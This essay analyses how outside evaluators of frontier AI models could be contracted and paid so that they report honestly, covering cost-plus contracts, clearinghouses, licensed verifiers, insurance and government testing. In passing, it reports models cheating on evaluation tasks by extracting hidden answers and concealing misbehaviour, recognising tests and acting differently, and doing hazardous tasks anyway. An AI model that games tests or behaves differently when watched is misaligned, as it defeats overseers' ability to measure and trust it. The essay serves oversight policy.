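When work is hard to check, there can be an economic case for cost-plus contracts, although the popular lesson from defence is that they make contractors careless with public money.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why home remodelling contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive, and commercial construction contracts often include such rewards. They answered that a homeowner can measure speed but not attention to detail, while a commercial buyer can specify and monitor quality.

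In their model, the builder divides his time between careful work, which nobody can measure, and speed, which the homeowner can. His pay is

S = αx + β

where x is the measured speed, α is the bonus for it and β is a flat sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that he will work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus and does not mind how he divides them. They also assume that the job is worthless without any careful work. If α is zero, the homeowner can simply ask for a sensible mixture of care and speed. If α is even slightly positive, an hour spent on speed always earns more than an hour spent on care, so the builder stops being careful and the job is worth nothing. The best bonus is therefore zero.

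For an evaluator, the careful work is searching hard for danger, and the part anyone can measure is keeping costs down. The bonus for keeping costs down is the share s in the earlier payment formula. This share is 1 under a fixed price and 0 under cost-plus. (Holmstrom and Milgrom's preferred "fixed wage" sounds like a fixed price but is closer to cost-plus, because the worker gains nothing by economising.) Laffont and Tirole's work on quality led to a similar conclusion.

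Andersson (2004) extends this reasoning to whether a government should do the work itself. In his model, in-house managers have less incentive to save money than contractors, and this improves quality if quality is hard enough to measure. This is an argument for having a public body's own staff test AI models, as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute do.

In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) also favour cost-plus for complex projects, but their reason is that plans change. Planning a complex project completely is expensive, so the buyer leaves gaps in the plan. When a gap leads to new work, a fixed-price contractor wants more money and the two sides haggle, whereas a cost-plus contractor does the work and adds it to the bill.

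Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, use a simpler version of the model. Let τ be the chance that the plan covers everything. For a given plan, their version implies that cost-plus is better if

(1 − τ)(v₁ − v₀) > c₁ − c₀

Here v₁ and v₀ are the project's value after a change of plan under cost-plus and fixed-price contracts respectively, and c₁ and c₀ are the corresponding costs. Suppose an evaluation costs $1.3 million under cost-plus and $1 million at a fixed price, and that haggling over a change to the fixed-price contract would destroy $800,000 of the evaluation's value. Cost-plus is then the better choice if the plan has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of needing a change.

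Private owners, who spend their own money on buildings, seem to choose contracts roughly as the model predicts. Between 1995 and 2000, private owners in Northern California negotiated 44 per cent of their non-residential building contracts and put 18 per cent out to open competitive bidding, while public bodies in the region used competitive bidding for 97 per cent of their projects. The private owners were more likely to negotiate when the project was complicated, and most negotiated contracts in the industry are cost-plus. The figures don't show whether these owners got better buildings.

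The plan for testing a frontier model can easily need changing. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if those attempts were left out. METR concluded that none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

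METR was not working for a fee. An evaluator paid a fixed price could have reported 11.3 hours, the figure METR's standard method gives, and moved on to the next client. An evaluator on a cost-plus contract could have billed for designing tasks that were harder to cheat on.

The case for cost-plus still depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that a worker will be careful when asked, as long as he has no financial incentive to do otherwise. But an evaluator whose client hopes for a pass has a reason outside the contract to look less carefully.

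### What an honest report could cost

Suppose a developer pays an outside evaluator $1 million a year and would normally keep hiring it for five years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that income is worth about $3.8 million today. If an adverse report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it would cost the evaluator 40 per cent of that sum, or about $1.5 million in expected income.

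The evaluator could write a false pass instead. If only 5 per cent of false passes are discovered, the penalty must exceed about $30 million ($1.5 million divided by 0.05) to make honesty more profitable, and a small firm could not pay that much.

This calculation treats the whole $1 million as profit, which overstates the loss to a firm that could cut its costs or find other work for its staff. The penalty needed also falls if false passes are easier to detect.

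| Evaluator's profit from the client | Penalty needed if 5% of false passes come to light | Penalty needed if 20% come to light |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a year | $30 million | $7.6 million |
| $200,000 a year | $6 million | $1.5 million |

Changing the type of contract would make much less difference. In the earlier model of a dishonest auditor, the gain from a false pass is V, the future work at risk, plus k, the money saved by skipping work. Here V is $1.5 million, and k is $500,000 at the fixed price in the cyberattack example. Under cost-plus, k is zero because the client would have reimbursed the cost of the skipped work. Switching to cost-plus would therefore reduce the gain from a false pass by a quarter.

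If the government pays the evaluator, V no longer includes fees from the developer but still includes access to the developer's next model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so METR did not need the developers' help.

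A developer that certifies its own model has far more at stake than losing a client. On the previous section's figures, a month's delay costs it $280 million, while the government fee is $700,000. If a false pass has a 5 per cent chance of coming to light, the penalty would have to exceed $5.6 billion to outweigh the gain from avoiding that delay. The developer might save up to $10 million by skipping tests under a fixed price, or overcharge by a similar amount under cost-plus. These sums would matter to taxpayers, but they are too small to much affect whether the developer passes its own model.

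### How much effort changes the answer

The evidence on AI evaluators from 2025 and 2026 includes no experiment like the one in Gujarat, so it can only help show whether an evaluator that did less work would reach a different answer.

Spending more on a test often raises a model's score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with many more tokens than usual. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost of a test. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, a larger budget added 11.9 points. The gains varied a lot between models,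 and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so its exact size is uncertain.

The results on hacking matter more for safety. McFadyen and colleagues used data from 71 exercises in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so even this very generous limit was too low to show how much they could do. With five attempts at each exercise, a full run could use nearly 18 billion tokens per model. An evaluator paying for those tokens out of a fixed price would have a strong reason to set a lower limit.

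Newer models also made better use of large budgets. If an agency agreed a price based on what it cost to test last year's model, the same money could buy a less complete test of this year's.

Spending more did not always help. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, raising the usual maximum budget by 14 million tokens per attempt, nearly doubling it, added only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and also gained about 0.3 points. An evaluator that billed for its tokens could have charged a great deal for the extra ones, although nobody could be sure beforehand that they would add so little. Whether such spending is gold-plating also depends on the decision the evaluation informs. A gain of 0.3 points could matter if the model is just below the danger threshold, but even 12 points are useless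 if it has already crossed it.

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a test of general office-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had different tools from the others, which may explain part of the difference. Starace cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of a set of coding problems with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with a lot.

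Scaffolds may affect what a model is able to do more than how it tends to behave. Starace reports that Gringras, in a much larger study of six models, found that scaffolds had little effect on safety scores when the question format was kept the same. Skimping on scaffolds would therefore do the most damage in tests for dangerous abilities.

These experiments show that an evaluator which stops early can badly underrate a model. It is still only a prediction that fixed prices would cause evaluators to stop early. Evaluators also limit their effort without fixed prices. For its main study of time horizons, for example, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds for two models and did less tuning for the others.

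### Models that recognise a test

A cheap evaluation would probably reuse well-known benchmarks, and AI models are increasingly good at recognising when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. It scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three American companies in the study, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones.

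Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results do not show how often a model considers the question unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites researchers who examined a model's internal workings and found signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But the suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the model may have been more suspicious when the danger was obvious. In one episode it wrote that the test might require a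 refusal, but did the hazardous task anyway.

Experiments disagree about whether recognising a test causes a model to behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that saying it was in a test had little effect on a model's behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Li and colleagues point out that a model might also misbehave in a test because it can tell that its actions have no real consequences, which would make it look less safe than it is.

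If recognising a test does change a model's behaviour, paying for more tests will not solve the problem. Suppose recognition explained the whole difference in the robot study. A test that the model always recognised would then show it acting unsafely 24 per cent of the time, when the true figure in use was 39 per cent. Running the test a thousand more times would make the 24 per cent estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 39. The evaluator would need more realistic tests or access to the model's internal workings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An evaluator that could only send the model questions and read its answers could not have done this.

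### Limits on access and time

Anthropic gave the evaluator Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another version on 26 January, then released the model in February. The system card, which Ivanov quotes in an online discussion, reports that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests but saw the model repeatedly mention that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and did not give a formal assessment.

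A less careful evaluator could have truthfully reported only that it had found no egregious misalignment, and many readers would have taken that as a pass. Apollo's decision counts in favour of evaluators' honesty, but it also shows that a contract would have to allow for more testing time, because the planned tests had turned out to be uninformative and better ones would have taken longer. A cost-plus contract would have paid for that time but could not have delayed the model's release.

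METR also had only a limited period in March 2026 to test an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The main difficulty was that METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models, so the short period does not fully explain the wide range. An evaluator that reuses old tasks to save money will have this problem with each new model.

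Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that tests which look only at a model's answers are losing their value for detecting deception, because models recognise them. Apollo would benefit commercially from demand for deeper testing, but the experiments on test recognition give its argument some support.

Developers usually decide how much time and access outside evaluators get. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, writes that developers bring in outside evaluators at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results. It adds that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power and could expose trade secrets. These burdens are real, but the same discretion would let a developer call in an evaluator too late to find much, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the developer chose the timing for technical or commercial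 reasons.

### What reaches the reader

A developer may also control what the evaluator can publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders usually see non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely learns, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

METR was unusually open about the terms of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. Both sides understood informally that this review was meant to protect confidential information, and METR says it did not change any conclusion or soften its tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

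Most reports have given much less detail about such arrangements. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, giving each 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it described various parts of the evaluation. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports, all from developers, scored anything on integrity. The reports by METR, Apollo and the UK institute scored zero on it.

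The scores measure disclosure, not honesty, so an excellent evaluation could score zero. Still, readers of most of these reports could not tell whether the evaluator had a fixed price, a cost-plus contract or no payment at all, so they would have had little chance of noticing if a contract distorted the findings.

The worst form of selective reporting would be to shop around for a pass, as issuers could for credit ratings. If a dangerous model had a 30 per cent chance of passing any one evaluation, and the evaluators' mistakes were independent, a developer that commissioned five evaluations would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to publish. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this with safety evaluations, but it would leave little trace because the contracts are confidential.

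### Are reputation and fear of accidents enough?

Optimists can reply that a developer does not want to release a dangerous model, because an accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and lead to much stricter laws. Suppose an accident would cost the developer $10 billion, and a month of testing that might prevent it would cost $280 million in lost revenue. The developer should test if it thinks testing has more than a 2.8 per cent chance of preventing the accident.

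This motive could easily outweigh anything in a government contract, but it depends on the developer's estimate of the danger. If its executives are as optimistic as Boeing's were about the 737 MAX and put the chance at 1 per cent, releasing the model now looks more profitable. The developer's calculation also leaves out most of the harm to other people, so the public might want the month of testing even if the chance is only 1 per cent.

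Evaluators have reputations to protect as well. In the example of the $1 million client, an exposed false pass might cost the evaluator all its clients and not just one. Suppose it has n equally valuable clients and exposure would end the business. A false pass avoids a 40 per cent chance of losing one client but adds a 5 per cent chance of losing all n. Honesty is the better policy if

0.05n > 0.4

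which means that the evaluator needs more than eight clients. The size of the fees makes no difference.

Six companies signed the White House accord, so an evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would struggle to find eight clients. With six, the chance of exposure would have to be above about 7 per cent, only a little above the 5 per cent assumed here. Reputation might therefore be nearly enough if outsiders checked evaluators' work now and then. But the effect of reputation would be much weaker for an evaluator that got most of its income from two developers.

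Relying on reputation also works only if evaluators become known for good work. Bajari and colleagues found that larger and more experienced builders tended to win negotiated contracts, as one would expect if customers relied on reputation. A building's owner suffers if the work is bad, so a builder gains customers by being known for good work. An AI developer might prefer a strict evaluator because it too would suffer from bad work, or because investors and customers would not believe a lenient one. But it might also prefer an evaluator known for finishing quickly and not causing trouble.

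Evaluators' behaviour so far gives the optimists some support. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026), in its review, publicly disagreed with part of the analysis. METR thought that Anthropic's alignment tests might be less sensitive than they seemed, because the model might have recognised them as tests. OpenAI approved the publication of METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour.

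Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to give METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than earlier outside evaluations had. A developer that cared only about passing quickly would have had no reason to agree to this.

Most of these examples involve METR, which could lose credits and access but receives no fees. Its candour is therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave if a developer provided a fifth of its income and could hire someone else next year.

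## How could evaluators be paid so that they report what they find?

An outside evaluator that reports bad news about a model risks losing its next contract with the developer, its access to the developer's next model and its staff's chances of being hired by the developer. Reformers have proposed several ways of paying evaluators that would remove at least one of these risks. Most of the proposals do little to curb the developer's eagerness to release the model, which is a separate problem.

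### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse as an intermediary between developers and auditors. Developers that opted in would pay it a fee. It would accredit auditing firms, help finance new ones and assign a firm to each audit. Developers would still fund the audits, but they could no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly.

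A clearinghouse that assigns and pays auditors would resemble the reformed system in Gujarat, which combined random assignment and central payment with re-checks. The clearinghouse would also need to repeat a sample of the audits, because an assigned auditor can still cut corners. It would have to pay for finished work whatever the auditor concluded.

The money should be easy to raise. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that the deepest audits could cost several million dollars a year. A levy of 0.01 per cent on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $6.7 million a year.

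Qualified people are much scarcer. The same paper estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including perhaps 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. According to the *Congressional Briefing* from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has about 800 staff just to oversee financial auditors, which is probably more people than work in all of AI assurance. If only one firm can test for biological risks, the clearinghouse cannot assign that test at random.

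But assignments don't have to be random to protect an auditor from retaliation, as long as the developer cannot influence them. If only one firm were qualified, the clearinghouse would assign it again whatever it had reported. Having only one firm would still make it hard to drop a bad auditor, and that firm might grow too friendly with a developer it audited every year.

The opt-in fee looks like a bigger weakness, because a developer that disliked an audit could leave the scheme. In the earlier example, an adverse report cost an evaluator about $1.5 million in expected income. If four auditors shared the clearinghouse's work equally, the one that wrote the report would bear only a quarter of that loss, or about $380,000. But the clearinghouse would bear the whole loss, and its officials might start sending lenient auditors to developers that were quick to take offence. A compulsory fee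 would solve this, but Congress dropped a similar plan for credit ratings in 2010.

Industry could also run the pool itself. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit administer a common fund, with rules on who qualifies as an assessor. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September 2026 that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a testing body. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Under either plan, no single developer could dismiss an auditor. But developers as a group might influence the rules on who qualifies, and they all have an interest in quick, predictable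 audits.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for developers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators. *Liability for misuse of models* describes a voluntary version, proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball, in which a government commission would license private bodies and developers could choose to seek their certificates. Fathom has turned Ball's idea into model legislation, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says developers would gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

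London's junior stock market, AIM, already works in a similar way. A company must hire a private "nominated adviser" to list there, and the adviser must confirm that the company meets the admission rules, monitor it and report breaches to the exchange. Connecticut is about to try something similar for AI. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a law enacted there this spring allows a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it.

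The argument for competition is that it gives private firms a reason to invent methods for testing AI. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) points out that many of the methods needed to predict and control AI do not exist yet, whereas drug regulators can draw on centuries of methodology.

They also have a reason to please their customers, and a developer may not want the verifier that is best at finding faults. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) suggests making it easy to switch regulators, for instance by requiring a regulator to hand over its test sets and results. Easy switching encourages efficiency, but it also makes honest reporting more expensive. If the chance of losing the $1 million client over an adverse report rose from 40 to 60 per cent, the expected cost of that report would rise from about $1.5 million to $2.3 million.

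Supporters reply that the government can set the incentives, since it grants the licences. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how it might do so. In the model, a verifier can be thorough, which costs it 1, or lazy, which costs nothing and catches nothing. Developers see which it has chosen before they decide how careful to be. A flat government payment doesn't affect the verifier's choice, because a lazy verifier receives it too.

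Paying verifiers a bounty for every unsafe developer they catch can fail when they do their job well. If thorough inspection persuades developers to behave safely, there is no one to catch, and the verifier has paid for the inspection without earning a bounty. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the verifier unless the government finds that the verifier missed something it should have caught.

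Let g be the government's payment and q the chance that it discovers a miss. A thorough verifier whose developers behave safely earns g − 1. A lazy one whose developers are unsafe earns g(1 − q) on average. Being thorough is more profitable if

gq > 1

If thoroughness costs $1 million and the government discovers every miss, a payment slightly above $1 million is enough. If it discovers only one miss in five, the payment must exceed $5 million. The scheme therefore needs officials who can find what the verifiers overlooked, and Bova and colleagues accept that the government would have to keep a strong capacity to monitor AI. They also warn that generous payments can lead to too much regulation where the risks are low. Their model matches developers with verifiers, so it does not cover cases where developers can choose their own verifier.

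*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* suggests a more promising approach, which is to reward good regulators with temporary exclusive access to part of the market. Developers in that part could not switch regulators, so their regulator would not have to fear losing them. But this arrangement would be closer to a clearinghouse than to a market.

A voluntary scheme has a further problem, because developers decide whether the certificate is worth having. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law on auditing AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* accepts that only government can set minimum standards for everyone.

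### Making an insurer hire the evaluator

The Institute for Law & AI favours compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer would risk its own capital on its assessment of the risk. The insurer could choose and pay the evaluator, use the evaluator's report to set the premium, and pay the victims if the model caused harm. The evaluator would then work for a company that loses money if an unsafe model passes.

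Suppose an evaluator finds a fault that raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If the policy covers the full amount, expected yearly claims rise from $100 million to $400 million, so the premium should rise by about $300 million. A month's delay cost the developer $280 million in the earlier example, so if the fault can be repaired in a month, the developer would save money by fixing it before release.

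If the insurer will cover only $1 billion, the premium rises by $30 million and the developer saves money by releasing at once. The developer might still have to pay the other $9 billion after an accident, but an optimistic executive can ignore a possible lawsuit more easily than a bill that is due now. How much insurance affects the release date therefore depends heavily on how much cover insurers will sell.

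Insurers are reluctant to sell much cover for AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover even for their existing multibillion-dollar lawsuits. The worst disasters would cost far more than any insurer could pay. Trout puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion.

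Insurers also have little experience to base prices on. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, replies that every new risk starts without loss data and that testers can probe an AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant. Nuclear insurers once estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. But this is a single success, and reactors change much more slowly than AI models, a difference Trout takes seriously. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests that the government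 should make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

Trout proposes to address the shortage of cover with a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), which Trout co-wrote, would have the mutual enforce standards and review members' incidents. If developers refused to form a mutual, Trout would let the government require the cover and push insurers into a joint company to provide it. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that developers would watch each other more closely if the law made them share the cost of each other's catastrophes.

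Sharing the cost of accidents also weakens each member's incentive to prevent its own. If six equal members split the cost of a $6 billion accident, each has a good reason to watch its rivals, but the member that caused the accident pays only $1 billion. The mutual would have to charge risky members more, so it would need evaluators whose findings those members could not influence.

An insurer also wants to reduce claims, which is not quite the same as reducing harm. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI evaluator working for such an insurer might come under pressure to write less down. As remedies, Trout proposes compulsory disclosure and liability that doesn't require proof of negligence. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland,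 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, though companies may still fight over who pays.

Having money at stake also does not guarantee good judgement. Before 2008 an AIG subsidiary sold protection on mortgage securities, and AIG needed a government rescue when those securities failed.

### Testing by government staff

A public body can test models with its own employees, whose salaries do not depend on any developer. The law gives the body its task, taxpayers fund it through a yearly budget, and the legislature and its auditors check the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart, CAISI, has substantially less.

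In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine auditing regimes, mostly in other high-risk industries, and recommended splitting the work. Public bodies would be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need deep access. Private auditors under public supervision could examine security and company governance, which are more familiar tasks.

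Governments struggle to match the salaries that developers offer. One solution is a body outside the civil service, such as the PCAOB. It is a non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules, standards and budget, according to *Financial Assurance* from the Commerce Department's NTIA. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

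Political pressure is harder to avoid. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the testing. But political officials are already involved in auditing. Stan reports that the director of national intelligence chairs the White House task force that agreed the deadlines for the six developers' auditors, and that Emil Michael is a vice chair. Michael wrote the Pentagon's case for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic might reasonably worry about how officials would use a bad test result.

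Private evaluators face political pressure too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. Congress could protect a public body by funding it for several years at a time, giving its director a fixed term and granting it the right to report directly to legislators. The funding probably matters most, because the Pentagon's test office had the right to report and still lost most of its civilian staff in 2025.

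Only a legal right of access would free a body that tests by invitation, such as CAISI, from its dependence on developers' goodwill.

### Assurance levels and independence rules

Any of these buyers would need to know how thorough an evaluation it was getting. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. Its many co-authors include staff of organisations that might sell such audits.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the audit could detect | What it could miss |
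|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless practices and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud; faults in systems that auditors did not sample |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment |
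| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

The levels would help with the evaluator that runs only the familiar benchmarks and keeps the money it saved. Readers would know from a level 1 label that the auditor could have missed abilities that need skilled elicitation, so a developer could not easily present the report as proof of safety.

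The independence rules become stricter at higher levels. Level 1 requires only standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. At level 2, auditors must observe a waiting period when they move between a developer and an auditing firm, publish the terms of their contracts, and spread their income over several clients. At level 3, somebody other than the developer must pay the auditors.

Evaluators can't easily spread their income across many clients when there are so few developers. In other industries, regulators have treated a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An evaluator that earned equal fees from the six signatories of the White House accord, and had no other clients, would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of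 work.

The paper's rules allow developers to pay for audits at levels 1 and 2, the levels that matter most at present. When it was published, the paper called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, so its ban on developer payment covered audits that hardly anyone could carry out. It urged progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026, but the auditors due by then under the White House accord will still work for the developers that hire them.

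Developers can object that deep audits are expensive and intrusive. The expense is trivial for the largest companies, although Desai warns that smaller ones could find it prohibitive. Access is a more serious concern, because a level 3 auditor would need to see the inner workings of every model and internal messages about safety, and a leak could give a rival years of research. To reduce this risk, the paper proposes that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

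Rules for firms may also fail to address the incentives of their employees. An evaluator might receive no money from a developer and still employ someone who hopes to work for that developer next year. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the conditions the AI Evaluator Forum drew up for its members' work overlook recent employment and pending job offers, and that they let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

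*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how people move between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund the evaluators. These ties suggest that evaluators may be tempted to soften their findings, but the paper does not identify any finding that was softened because of them. Long waiting periods between these jobs would reduce the temptation, but they would also reduce the number of auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a compromise in which recent employees of a developer may do narrow technical tasks but may not lead the audit.

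### Contract terms borrowed from defence

A government or clearinghouse that buys evaluations would still have to write the contracts, and several ideas from weapons buying could help. Take again the agency that wants to know whether a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack.

It first pays one team $200,000 to design the tests and write down which results would count as a fail. A different firm then runs the tests. Separate contracts make it harder for testers to avoid a system's weak points, as Army testers allegedly did with the Bradley, or to start without a pass mark, as happened with the augmented-reality headset. Neither team may own shares in the developer, sell it other services, or include people who recently worked there.

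The testing contract is cost-plus, with an estimated cost of $1 million, a fixed fee of $70,000 and a cap of $1.5 million on costs. To spend more than the estimate, the firm must explain why the results so far do not answer the question. After GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, METR could have made a strong case for more money. The agency would approve the extra work if its expected benefit exceeded its cost, the same test given earlier for gold-plating.

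The agency also chooses one evaluation in five at random and pays a third firm $600,000 to repeat the main parts. This adds an average of $120,000 to each evaluation and brings the expected total to about $1.4 million if the work stays within its estimate. Because honest evaluators can disagree, the third firm should first try to reproduce the result with the original settings and records, and only then try its own methods. A failure to reproduce the result would suggest carelessness or dishonesty, while a different answer from a new method might only show that the first method was weak.

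Re-tests deter cheating much better when combined with the other terms. At a fixed price, an evaluator that skips the elicitation saves $500,000. If one cheat in five is detected, the penalty must exceed $2.5 million to make skipping unprofitable, even if the evaluator has no client to lose. Under the cost-plus contract, the evaluator saves nothing by skipping the work, so the risk of losing future government contracts should be enough to deter it. This assumes that the law guarantees access to the developer's models.

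A spending cap on a weapons contract is hard to enforce, because refusing more money may leave the buyer with an unfinished ship or aircraft. An unfinished evaluation is more useful, because the evaluator can still truthfully report that nobody has yet shown the model to be safe. If the rules treat that report as a fail, the agency can refuse more money without losing everything it has paid for, and the developer has a reason to cooperate quickly. But an agency that wants to use the model may be tempted to treat the report as a pass.

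These contracts also require three competent teams for each evaluation, in a field that has few. Government staff could design the tests and run some of the re-tests, so that only one or two outside firms were needed. The agency would need good technical staff anyway, to judge whether a request for more money made sense.

### Losing a client and delaying a release

The designs differ in how well they protect an evaluator that finds a fault. The table is based on the assumptions that the clearinghouse assigns auditors without consulting developers and that the insurer hires the evaluator.

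| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays, and for what | Who checks the evaluator | Who suffers from a false pass | Fear of losing the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers through a pool, for finished audits | Clearinghouse, under government oversight | The public; the auditor if it loses accreditation | Mostly removed; fully only if developers cannot leave |
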